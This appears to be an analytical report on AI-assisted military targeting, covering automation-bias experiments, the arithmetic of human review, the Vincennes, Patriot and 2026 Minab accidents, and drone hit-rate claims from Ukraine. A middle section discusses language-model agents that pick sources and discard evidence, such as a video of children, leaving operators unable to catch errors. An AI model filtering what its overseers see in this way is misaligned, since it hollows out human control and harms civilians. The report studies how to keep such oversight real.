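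Users also notice some failures much more easily than others. Suppose a unit launches 200 drones. Sixty miss, and two lose their video links and hit civilian cars. The unit will notice the 60 misses because the enemy vehicles are still there. It may record the two strikes on cars as hits, or never learn what happened, and the soldier's rule of dropping whatever fails doesn't help with failures nobody recognises. The developer will then learn a lot about how to make the drone hit more often but almost nothing about how to make it spare civilians.

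Steckler thinks Ukraine's approach works for cheap drones that a person still operates, but that there is less tolerance for unreliability in fully autonomous ones. The distinction is sensible, although a drone's price is a poor guide to the harm it can do, since a $400 drone that attacks the wrong car can kill as many people as an expensive missile.

A force could limit the risk by giving each new version to one unit first, in an area with few civilians, while other units keep the old one. It would need to decide beforehand which mistakes would end the trial, save the video, and send another drone to check what each strike hit. These checks would take drones and crews away from the fighting, so a force under pressure will be tempted to skip them.

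## Experiments on operators' reliance on AI advice

No test finds every fault in an AI weapon, so armed forces rely on operators to catch some of its mistakes. Catching mistakes is the operator's main contribution to safety with decision-support systems such as Maven and Agent Network. Researchers have studied how well people do this by giving them advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow it.

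### Telling good reliance from bad

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available information shows that it is wrong. Approving a strike on a crane because the software labels it a "missile launcher", even though the video shows a crane, would be an error of commission. Overlooking a school next to the target because the software gave no warning would be an error of omission. The opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, is to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that the machine is reliable.

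Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, so an officer may say in a survey that they distrust AI and still approve every recommendation on the screen during a night shift. *Calibrated trust* means reliance that rises and falls with a system's actual reliability. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a definition in which it depends on people's ability to "discriminate correct and incorrect AI advice" and act on the difference.

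To measure how well people judge when to follow AI advice, experimenters need cases with known answers. A participant answers alone, sees the advice and then answers again. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only cases where the first answer differs from the advice. Among these cases, over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that people switch to, and under-reliance is the share of right advice that they reject.

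A study that reports only how often operators switch to the software's answer can't show how well they judge its advice. Suppose two operators each disagree with the software on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the software is right on 50 of them. The first operator switches 30 times when the software is right and 30 times when it is wrong. The second switches 45 times when it is right and 10 times when it is wrong. Their overall switching rates are similar, at 60% and 55%, but the first ends up with 50 correct answers, no better than tossing a coin, and the second with 85.

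### Friendly or enemy aircraft

The largest experiment with a military task had 9,000 participants in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked them to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person did ten rounds in which the aircraft was partly hidden and the time limit was 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds they then got advice, supposedly from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still undergoing testing, but the advice was actually right or wrong at random.

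People with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people who knew somewhat more and fell to 16% among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. That may be true, but their main measure is switching, and the group that switched most did not necessarily make the most mistakes. Participants also got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, which is hardly better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer to the advice.

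Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier sample who were at most 25 years old and had attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could check the aircraft against a guide. When the AI advice was wrong in these rounds, the cadets switched to it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%.

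This is encouraging, because future officers might well have deferred to machines more than civilians do. The cause of the difference is less clear. The cadets had studied military technology and AI, but they were also much better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right compared with the civilians' 52%. The difference remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores, though five rounds are a crude measure of skill. The cadets also took part three years later than the civilians. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training caused the difference.

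They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. That figure is probably too high, because it seems to include rounds in which the participant had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The cadets' percentage is based on 516 rounds, which is roughly the number of easier rounds in which they would have received any AI advice.

The same way of counting makes the 8.3% look better than it is. If the cadets' first answers were right as often as in practice, 23% were already wrong, and wrong advice would have confirmed them. The cadets would then have ended with the wrong answer in about 31% of the rounds with wrong advice. The same estimate for the civilians is about 66%.

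The cadets switched almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%), while the civilians hardly reacted to the description. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as good calibration, since officers ought to rely more on tested systems. But in the experiment, the "extensively tested" advice was wrong just as often. An officer who takes test results seriously will rely on a system too much if the results are misleading, for instance because they come only from the seller.

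### Simulated drone strikes

People deferred far more in an experiment in which they could not check the answer. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues showed participants eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They then showed one image again without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded everyone that mistakes could kill children. The robot's opinions were random, and it disagreed with the participant in half of the 12 rounds.

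| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, from a university | 423, online |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| First answers that were right | 72% | 65% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

The participants were not necessarily foolish, because they were unsure of their own answers and nobody told them afterwards who had been right. The robot's frequent disagreement was only weak evidence that it was unreliable, though Holbrook and colleagues suggest it might have made participants suspicious. Even a robot that was right 95% of the time would have disagreed with a typical participant in three or four of the first experiment's 12 rounds, compared with six for the robot used. The experiment therefore measures how far people trust an unfamiliar machine by default. Operators in war are often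 in the same position, because they seldom learn whom a strike killed.

In the second experiment, some participants got advice from a talking humanoid robot and others from a plain machine that displayed its opinion in a text box. The advice was worthless in both cases. Participants changed their answers after 68% of disagreements with the humanoid and 65% of disagreements with the plain machine, so the lifelike manner slightly increased their trust in the advice.

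### Serving officers and a three-month trial

Senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges were more discriminating, at least when rating imaginary AI systems. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey in which they rated their trust in such systems from 0 to 1. Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Trust fell most sharply, by about 0.3, for systems that caused the most civilian deaths.

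The officers were told how precise each system was and how many civilians it killed, information that real commanders most want and usually lack. The survey also didn't test whether the officers would notice a wrong recommendation. One officer wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy" before a system could strike without a person to hold accountable. Where targets are rare, most alerts from a system that accurate can still be false. International regulation raised trust by about 0.1, which is justified only if the regulation also makes the system safer.

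*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied people who had time to get to know their adviser. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked in a simulated command centre with either a robot or a human assistant. They then chose how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. When the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their choice. When it then recommended the opposite, 28 of those 30 changed again. The robot influenced the cadets about as much as the human did.

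The dilemma had no correct answer, so these changes weren't necessarily mistakes. The experiment also had no group that reconsidered without advice, and some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. Still, it is worrying that a sentence or two of advice could move so many of them in one direction and then back.

### What helps people notice wrong advice

**Explanations.** Explanations do not always help people judge software's advice. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model mostly made people follow wrong predictions more often, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. But *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes an experiment in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones.

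An explanation probably helps most when it points to something the operator can check. If the explanation is "The object is a gun because of the long barrel at the upper left," the operator can look at that part of the picture and may see a harvester's unloading pipe instead. They can't check a fluent paragraph about enemy tactics against the picture in this way.

**Displayed confidence.** The healthcare review lists confidence signals among the features that helped clinicians match their trust to the software's competence. But a soldier may not know how to act on a confidence score. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* (2025) asks whether a "59% chance of attack" would justify lethal force. The score also has to be accurate, because an overconfident score for an unfamiliar object may reassure operators just when they should be most careful.

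In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, time pressure didn't make automation bias more frequent, but it led participants to give the advice more weight and perform worse. Extra time doesn't reliably reduce reliance on AI, however. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), on emergency medicine, cites an earlier study in which people with more time were more likely to drop their first decision and accept the AI's. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people thought for longer when more was at stake, yet they tended to defer more to wrong advice. The increase in deference was only a trend, but the result gives little reason to expect operators to be more critical of advice when lives depend on it.

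**Training and experience.** In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public judged teaching questions with an AI's label beside each one. When the label was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the public 76%. The tutors' advantage disappeared when the AI gave written reasoning without highlighting the relevant text. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a study in which experienced pilots were more likely than novices to miss problems that the automation hadn't reported. Neither the tutor study nor the West Point study assigned people to training at random, so neither can show how much training would help.

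Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on planning healthy meals, in which people overtrusted AI less when they were forced to think analytically. An armed force could do something similar by having the operator classify the object before seeing the software's label. This is promising because it gives the operator their own opinion to compare with the advice. But it would slow the operator down, and armed forces buy these systems largely to save time.

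### From volunteers to a targeting staff

Most participants in these experiments were civilians or students. They sat alone at a screen, and nobody died if they were wrong. Real operators may do better, because they know the area, can ask for another look and have far more reason to care. They may also do worse, because they are tired and have to keep up with the pace of operations.

In the aircraft and drone experiments, the advice was wrong about half the time. A good targeting system would be wrong much less often, which could make its mistakes harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people make more automation bias errors when the automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

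Targeting is also usually the work of a staff. If three people review each recommendation, and each independently rejects 30% of the wrong ones, only 34% of the wrong ones get past all three. But if the second and third reviewers assume that the first has checked the video, they may catch almost no additional errors. None of these experiments measured how much additional reviewers help. Kahn and colleagues recommend experiments with teams, partly because a commander could order a staff to trust the software more than its accuracy warrants, whatever its members think.

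An armed force could run such a test during its exercises by planting wrong recommendations and counting how many the staff approves. Airports already test their X-ray screeners by adding images of weapons to pictures of harmless bags. With 100 planted errors, the measured rejection rate would be accurate to within about nine percentage points. To keep errors as rare as one in 100, the staff would have to review 10,000 recommendations.

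### How much review can achieve

Suppose software recommends 1,000 strikes, of which 100 are wrong. The operator rejects 30% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. That leaves 925 strikes, of which 70 are wrong. The review has reduced the error rate only from 10% to 7.6%.

In general, if a share e of the recommendations are wrong, and the operator rejects a share d of the wrong ones and r of the right ones,

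error rate after review = e(1 − d) / (e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − r))

| Wrong per 1,000 | Wrong ones rejected | Right ones rejected | Wrong strikes | All strikes | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 5% | 70 | 925 | 7.6% |
| 100 | 30% | 0% | 70 | 970 | 7.2% |
| 100 | 60% | 5% | 40 | 895 | 4.5% |
| 100 | 90% | 5% | 10 | 865 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 90% | 30% | 10 | 640 | 1.6% |
| 20 | 30% | 5% | 14 | 945 | 1.5% |

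An operator who rejects fewer right recommendations prevents fewer useful strikes but barely changes the error rate. Review makes a large difference only if the operator catches most of the mistakes. To bring the error rate down to 1%, the operator would have to reject 91% of the wrong recommendations. Developers could also reach 1% without any improvement in the operator if they improved the software until only about 14 recommendations in 1,000 were wrong.

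Better software may make the operator less alert, but it is usually still worth having. For example, if the software makes 100 wrong recommendations and the operator catches 30% of them, 70 wrong strikes remain. If better software makes only 20 and the operator catches 10% of them, 18 remain.

By the estimate above, the West Point cadets would have rejected about 69% of the wrong advice and the civilians about 34%. Both rates are well below 91%, even though both groups could check the answer against a guide. An official who approves a targeting system should therefore not assume that human review will make up for a high error rate, unless someone has measured how often the system's actual users reject its wrong advice.

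### When agents choose what the operator sees

The illustration assumes that the operator has some way to recognise a mistake. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that this assumption fails when agents built on language models combine the intelligence. Such an agent chooses its own sources and subgoals, and decides how to interpret conflicting reports and when to ask a person. These choices largely explain why one target is hit and not another. Davidovic holds that human judgment must, at a minimum, be a real part of the explanation for the outcome. A person's final approval doesn't meet that standard if the agent has made the important choices.

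Davidovic compares the operator to a prosecutor who charges an innocent person because a police officer left out a video that proved an alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the officer's omission mainly explains the charge. Similarly, an agent might discard a drone video of children entering a building because it rated the feed as unreliable. The operator would see only an intercepted message and a satellite picture, both of which support the strike, so looking at them more carefully wouldn't help.

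Davidovic also considers whether people could exercise their judgment earlier, when they develop and test the agent, or could monitor it as it works. Davidovic argues that judgment during development and testing is too remote, because the agent changes its plans as the situation changes. Monitoring would involve far too much information for a person, so another AI would have to do it, and that AI would make its own interpretations. Davidovic considers a ban on these agents unrealistic and recommends better tests, safeguards that no language model interprets, and limits on how far removed human judgment may be from the outcome.

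The argument is philosophical and isn't based on an experiment. Commanders have always depended on intelligence officers who choose what to show them, and the police officer in the comparison is human too. Davidovic could reply that with a human staff, at least somebody has judged the facts and can answer questions about them. That matters for responsibility, but safety depends on whether the agent or the staff leaves out important facts more often, and no public test has shown which does.

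There are three good reasons to keep a person in the process anyway. One is responsibility, since a named officer who must approve each strike has a reason to take care, and investigators know whom to question. But requiring approval doesn't by itself lower the error rate. It can also shift blame from the people who bought and approved the software to an operator who had no way of seeing the mistake.

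Operators can also stop the system. An operator who can't judge a single recommendation may still notice that three strikes in one morning have hit delivery vans, and halt it. If a fault causes five wrong strikes a day, stopping after one day instead of seven prevents 30 of them. The benefit is substantial, but it comes too late for the first victims and depends on someone quickly checking what each strike hit.

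The most promising reply to Davidovic is to build better interfaces. The screen could show the original picture and its age, separate what a sensor recorded from what the agent inferred, and list important evidence that the agent set aside. An operator who saw "one video excluded, 20 minutes old" could open it and see the children. But an agent may set aside thousands of items, and if it also chooses which to list, the operator is again relying on its judgment.

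A fixed rule could avoid part of this problem. For example, ordinary software could always display the latest video of the target, regardless of the agent's assessment. This would help only with mistakes that the video can reveal, and the operator would need time to watch it. An armed force could test whether the video is worth the delay by planting the same errors with and without it and comparing how many errors operators reject in each case.

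## Accident investigations: Vincennes, Patriot and Minab

Accident investigators study people who were doing the job under real pressure, whereas researchers often test volunteers. Using recordings and interviews, investigators can often establish what the machine displayed, what its users believed and what they had time to check. Two of the best-documented cases, Vincennes and Patriot, involve older automation with hand-written rules and no machine learning. In the third case, Minab, US forces were using Maven.

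### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighter jets also used. About seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship's combat system, Aegis, tracked the aircraft by radar and recorded its measurements on tape. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Navy's investigation, found that the tapes showed a normal commercial flight. The plane climbed steadily along a civil air route, and its transponder, a radio that answers radar signals with a code, was sending a civilian code.

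People in the ship's control room believed an F-14 fighter was diving at them. Shortly before the launch, the airliner was at about 12,000 feet and climbing, but one operator reported it at 7,800 feet and others called out that it was descending. The mistake probably began when an operator reported a military transponder code. Fogarty's team thought the operator had left the equipment listening at Bandar Abbas after the airliner flew on, and so picked up a military aircraft on the ground there. After that, the crew seem to have interpreted new information to fit their belief that they were under attack. Fogarty's report suggested that stress and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role.

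The captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. In that time someone could have compared two altitude readings. An airliner climbing at 2,000 feet a minute gains more than 300 feet in ten seconds, so readings ten seconds apart would have shown that it wasn't diving. But the large screens didn't display altitude. An operator had to read it from a small display and work out whether it was rising, while the ship was manoeuvring and firing its guns. A crew member looked for the flight in an airline timetable but missed it, perhaps because it had left 27 minutes late. The crew also radioed warnings, mostly on a military frequency that airliners don't monitor.

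Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, writes that Aegis mislabelled the airliner with a fighter's symbol, and names automation bias as a primary cause. Fogarty's evidence doesn't fit that explanation well, because the crew trusted one another's reports over the computer's correct altitude data. They might have held fire if they had deferred to the computer more.

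Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, but also recommended showing altitude on the large screens. The design didn't suit people who had to read it during a battle. Some later analysts blame the system more directly. Aegis had changed the airliner's track number and reused the old one for another aircraft, so an operator who typed in the old number may have read the altitude of a plane that really was descending.

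### Patriot, 2003

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its computer classifies each object on its radar by features such as speed and flight path, and in automatic mode the system fires unless the crew intervenes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the three people in them.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. The computer classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, concluded that the classification rules covered missiles from all over the world and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required.

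The crew had other ways to identify the jet, but none worked. Friendly aircraft are supposed to answer an electronic challenge with a secret code. The Tornado didn't answer, and the board thought the most likely cause was a power failure in its equipment. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler identification mode. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it had no direct link to the headquarters that could have told the crew about returning aircraft.

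The crew had about one minute to decide. Their instructors had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the jet's path changed. But if the target had been a real missile, waiting could have got the crew killed.

On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. US Central Command's investigation concluded that the Army had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) describes how the battery's operating mode contributed. After the Tornado's loss, crews were keeping their launchers on standby as a precaution. When a missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers made ready, but the battery was still in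 automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready.

A 2005 review of Patriot's performance by the Defense Science Board, an expert panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the electronic identification system had performed poorly, a problem already known from exercises, and that batteries had too little information about other aircraft in the area. The board also criticised the reliance on largely automatic operation, which suited a heavy missile attack. In this war Patriot faced nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one flight in 4,000 for a missile, it would have raised about ten false alarms, more than the number of real missiles.

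Machine learning would make it harder to work out what to fix after such an accident. Investigators could see that Patriot's hand-written rules were too broad, and engineers could narrow them. If a learned model mistook a Tornado for a missile, investigators could reproduce the error by running the radar data through the model again, but they would find no rule to correct.

A crew using a learned model could face the same problems with people and procedures, such as having one minute to decide, an unreadable display or no link to headquarters. The Patriot case also shows the danger of using a weapon in conditions its automatic mode wasn't designed for.

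### Minab, 2026

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, near the Strait of Hormuz. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that teachers had phoned parents to collect their children early after hearing that bombs were falling on Tehran. One father left with his son about ten minutes before the explosions. Munitions struck at least five buildings in the compound, which also contained a base of the Revolutionary Guard, an Iranian paramilitary force.

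Sources give different death tolls. The research group Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, and puts the total between 157 and 168. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, according to the Associated Press. Human Rights Watch (2026) noted that Iranian authorities told the New York Times at least 175 people had died. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 156, including 120 children. The Airwars count is probably the most reliable because it lists individuals.

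The school building was once part of the base. Separate entrances were added between mid-2015 and early 2016, according to a Washington Post analysis of satellite pictures carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. According to Shrivastav's *Minab School Strike*, pictures from the following year showed brightly painted structures and a football field.

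An American intelligence analyst noticed in 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school. According to a U.S. Senate letter of 13 July 2026 that summarises press reports, the analyst noted this in a digital tool that wasn't connected to the database the military uses to develop targets, and nobody updated the database even though analysts reviewed the site several more times. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries, and that its automated replacement is years late.

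The site therefore remained on record as a military facility. Officers at Central Command used outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency to produce the strike coordinates, according to a press report cited by Human Rights Watch. The software planners used to develop targets contained warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said officials bypassed these warnings for "expediency".

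Planners could have found the school with an internet search, in Iranian business listings or by comparing new satellite pictures with old ones. They had far more time than the crews of the Vincennes or the Patriot batteries. The Senate letter mentions weeks of planning. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) says reviewers would normally check targets a last time in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Spending half an hour on each of the first day's 1,000 targets would have taken 500 hours, or about three working days for 20 people.

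Another procedure, called target vetting, checks the intelligence behind a target but is optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but according to The Decoder, it's unclear whether Central Command used it. Jack Shanahan, who once led Project Maven, told the newspaper that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

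### Public statements and leaks

Officials have said little about Minab on the record. According to ProPublica, President Trump told reporters on 7 March that the attack was "done by Iran", without giving evidence. In late June he still said, "I don't think it was us." Defense Secretary Hegseth has confirmed an investigation and promised to publish the report "when the appropriate time is right". On 19 May the head of Central Command said the inquiry was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026).

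In October, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026), from the progressive news site Common Dreams, reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections. The elections took place on 3 November, and the Pentagon had still not released the findings by 26 November.

Not all the evidence of American responsibility depends on leaks. The open-source research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school, and the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. An unnamed US official also told NPR in March that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault (Michigan Public, 2026).

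The account of the analyst's note, the ignored warnings and the role of AI comes mainly from anonymous officials. It is more credible because several news organisations have reported similar details, but they may have spoken to some of the same people. Officials who worked on the databases, the software or the target list also have reasons to blame one another.

According to Shrivastav, a UN investigation found reasonable grounds to conclude that the Minab strike and another US attack that day were war crimes. Because the law requires targets to be verified, the time available and the warnings that planners received also matter legally.

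### Two readings of Minab

In March, Albergotti argued in the news outlet Semafor that people had caused the error and that AI might have prevented it. Central Command had probably chosen the compound from a list that analysts had compiled over decades. At the time, AI mainly helped to identify unknown or moving targets. In Albergotti's account, the school was on the list because people had missed changes in the satellite pictures or failed to record them.

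Crootof, a law professor writing for the legal site Lawfare, blames the way the Pentagon chooses targets. ProPublica reports that the Pentagon under Hegseth had dismantled about 90% of a programme for preventing civilian deaths, and that Central Command had cut its team from ten people to one. Before a campaign, such teams would have mapped where civilians lived and updated the no-strike list of places that forces must not attack, such as schools and hospitals. Crootof argues that AI can spread the effects of bad data faster, but that removing it from a process that doesn't check its data wouldn't make the process safe.

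An earlier mistake, made without AI, supports this reading. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, partly because American databases still listed the embassy at its old address.

In September 2026 Bloomberg published an investigation, based on more than two dozen current and former officials, that gives AI a larger role. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon inquiry. According to that account, the causes include outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI.

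*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter openly hostile to the Trump administration, relays Bloomberg's report and gives some further details. Maven helped staff compile and vet target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but it didn't do so for Minab. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site before the strike.

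Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. The head of its British business said in a BBC interview carried by MyJoyOnline that a human always makes the final decision.

Palantir may be right that Maven did what the contract required. But if staff believed the software checked the age of its data, and it didn't, then nobody was checking. The company and its customer could each think the other was responsible. Testing the software against its specification wouldn't reveal this problem, but an exercise with real staff and a few outdated records might.

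In both readings, the record was wrong because people hadn't updated it. The readings differ on whether the staff would have caught the mistake if they had worked more slowly and without Maven. The reported expectation that Maven would flag old data supports Bloomberg's reading. But analysts had already reviewed the site several times over the years without correcting the database, so more time might not have helped. The public evidence that the record was out of date is much stronger than the evidence that AI removed a check that would have worked.

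Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Minab strike supports their point whichever explanation of it is right, because an officer who approves a strike on a supposed naval facility can't prevent this kind of error without seeing evidence that the record is wrong.

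### Changes after the strike

According to Erfan, Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for reasons to disqualify the target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. Some targeting experts want software to automatically check targets against public services such as Google Maps and pass any conflicts to a person. The school would have been an easy case for such a check because maps had marked it as a school since at least 2013.

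These additions address the error that investigators found. They would be less useful for a school that opened last month or a family sheltering in an abandoned barracks, because neither would appear on a public map. Staff may also check less carefully once they know the software looks for outdated records. Testers should therefore measure how many outdated records the new functions find alone, and how many the staff and software find together.

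Central Command also refilled "a handful" of its civilian-harm posts for the Iran campaign, according to ProPublica. Public reports don't mention any decision to make target vetting compulsory or to stop planners from bypassing warnings about old intelligence. Either change would be simple to describe and fairly easy to audit, but it would slow the production of targets, which is presumably why planners bypassed the warnings.

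### From one accident to a failure rate

An investigation can show how a failure happened, which often suggests a fix, but it can't establish how often such failures happen, because that also requires counting the times when nothing went wrong.

The Patriot's friendly-fire rate in 2003 depends heavily on what is counted. Patriot batteries engaged nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 2 of 11 engagements, or 18%, were against their own side. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so the same two losses amount to about one per 20,000 sorties. Both figures are correct, but a commander deciding whether to trust a Patriot launch would care about the first, and a pilot deciding whether to fly would care about the second. Even a perfect investigation of the Tornado's loss could have left investigators unable to calculate either figure.

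There is no reliable count of targeting errors in the campaign that included the Minab strike. The error rate can't be inferred from the one school known to have been hit among more than 1,000 targets on the first day. That strike attracted attention because it killed so many children, whereas a missile that hit an empty clinic might have been recorded as a success. US forces had struck 13,000 targets by the end of the first month, and it is unknown how many others were chosen from outdated records.

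Knowing the outcome can also make a warning look more informative than it was. Suppose 400 of the first 1,000 targets carried the same alert about old intelligence, and 399 of them were still military sites. The alert alone would have done little to help planners find the school, although checking all 400 targets would have helped. If only five targets carried the alert, ignoring it would look much more reckless. The press reports don't give the number of targets that carried it.

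Larger collections of accidents have the same limitation. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of all civilian-harm incidents in Afghanistan. That finding is a good reason to work on identification, but it doesn't show what share of strikes harmed civilians.

Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". The military could check by picking 300 of the 13,000 targets at random and investigating each as thoroughly as Minab, whether or not anyone had complained. If all 300 had been identified correctly, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the targets were misidentified. If 15 were wrong, the best estimate would be 5%, or about 650 mistaken targets in a month. Investigators can't visit most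 sites in Iran, but they could compare each target's record with satellite pictures from the week before the strike. Such pictures would have been enough to identify the school in Minab.

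## Performance reports from Ukraine and Gaza

Nobody has published a check of a random sample of completed strikes in Ukraine or Gaza. Outsiders learn about how AI weapons perform in those wars from soldiers' estimates, manufacturers' statements, wreckage and interviews with unnamed officers.

### How terminal guidance works

Russian troops often protect a valuable vehicle with a portable jammer that cuts radio links within 200 to 300 metres. Terminal guidance lets a drone pilot mark the target from outside that zone and leave the rest of the flight to the drone. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews, describes how The Fourth Law's module does this. The pilot flies by video until the target appears in a zoomed part of the picture, then flips a switch. A red square closes around the target and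 the on-board computer takes over, without needing the radio link. One algorithm follows the target as it moves, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps correcting the target's outline.

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test flight outside Kyiv. A company employee drove an old car along a dirt road. The pilot marked the car and let go of the control stick, and the drone, which can steer itself for the last 500 metres, flew to it. The company chose the place and the target, so the flight shows that the mechanism works but not how often it works in battle.

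A hit rate for terminal guidance measures only how well the drone reaches whatever the pilot marked, even if that is an ambulance.

### Where the hit rates come from

The best-known figures come from CSIS, which reports that about 10 to 20% of attacks succeed without guidance and about 70 to 80% succeed with it. These are estimates from interviews, not a count of launches. Several people from different military organisations and companies agreed with the estimates, but the companies profit from high figures, and the military interviewees may have been repeating a number they had heard.

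Guided drones were also still rare. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built nearly two million drones. Breaking Defense (2025) calculated that adding AI guidance to half of the next year's drones would bring "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". But if Ukraine used two million drones in both years, and guidance made half of them three or four times as likely to hit, there would be only 2 to 2.5 times as many hits.

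The benefit also depends on the pilot. According to CSIS, highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50% of the time without guidance, so raising that rate to 70 to 80% would multiply their hits by 1.4 to 2.7. CSIS adds that a force may need only one or two guided drones per target instead of eight or nine. This may be the same estimate in another form, because a 12% hit rate means about eight attempts per hit and a 75% hit rate means about 1.3.

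A success rate can change a lot depending on what it counts. If 40 of 100 guided drones crash or lose their link before the pilot can mark a target, and 45 of the other 60 hit, the success rate is 75% of the drones that locked on but 45% of those launched. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who flew FPV drones in Ukraine, wrote in 2025 that about 43% of his team's flights hit their target. The figure fell to between 20 and 30% when he included requests that the team had to refuse because of weather, technical faults or jamming.

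The definition of a hit was also loose. Ukrainian forces expect a guided drone to strike within a "reasonable radius", so it will probably hit a tank or trench somewhere but may miss the weak point where a strike would destroy the tank. In a street, there could be civilians within the same radius.

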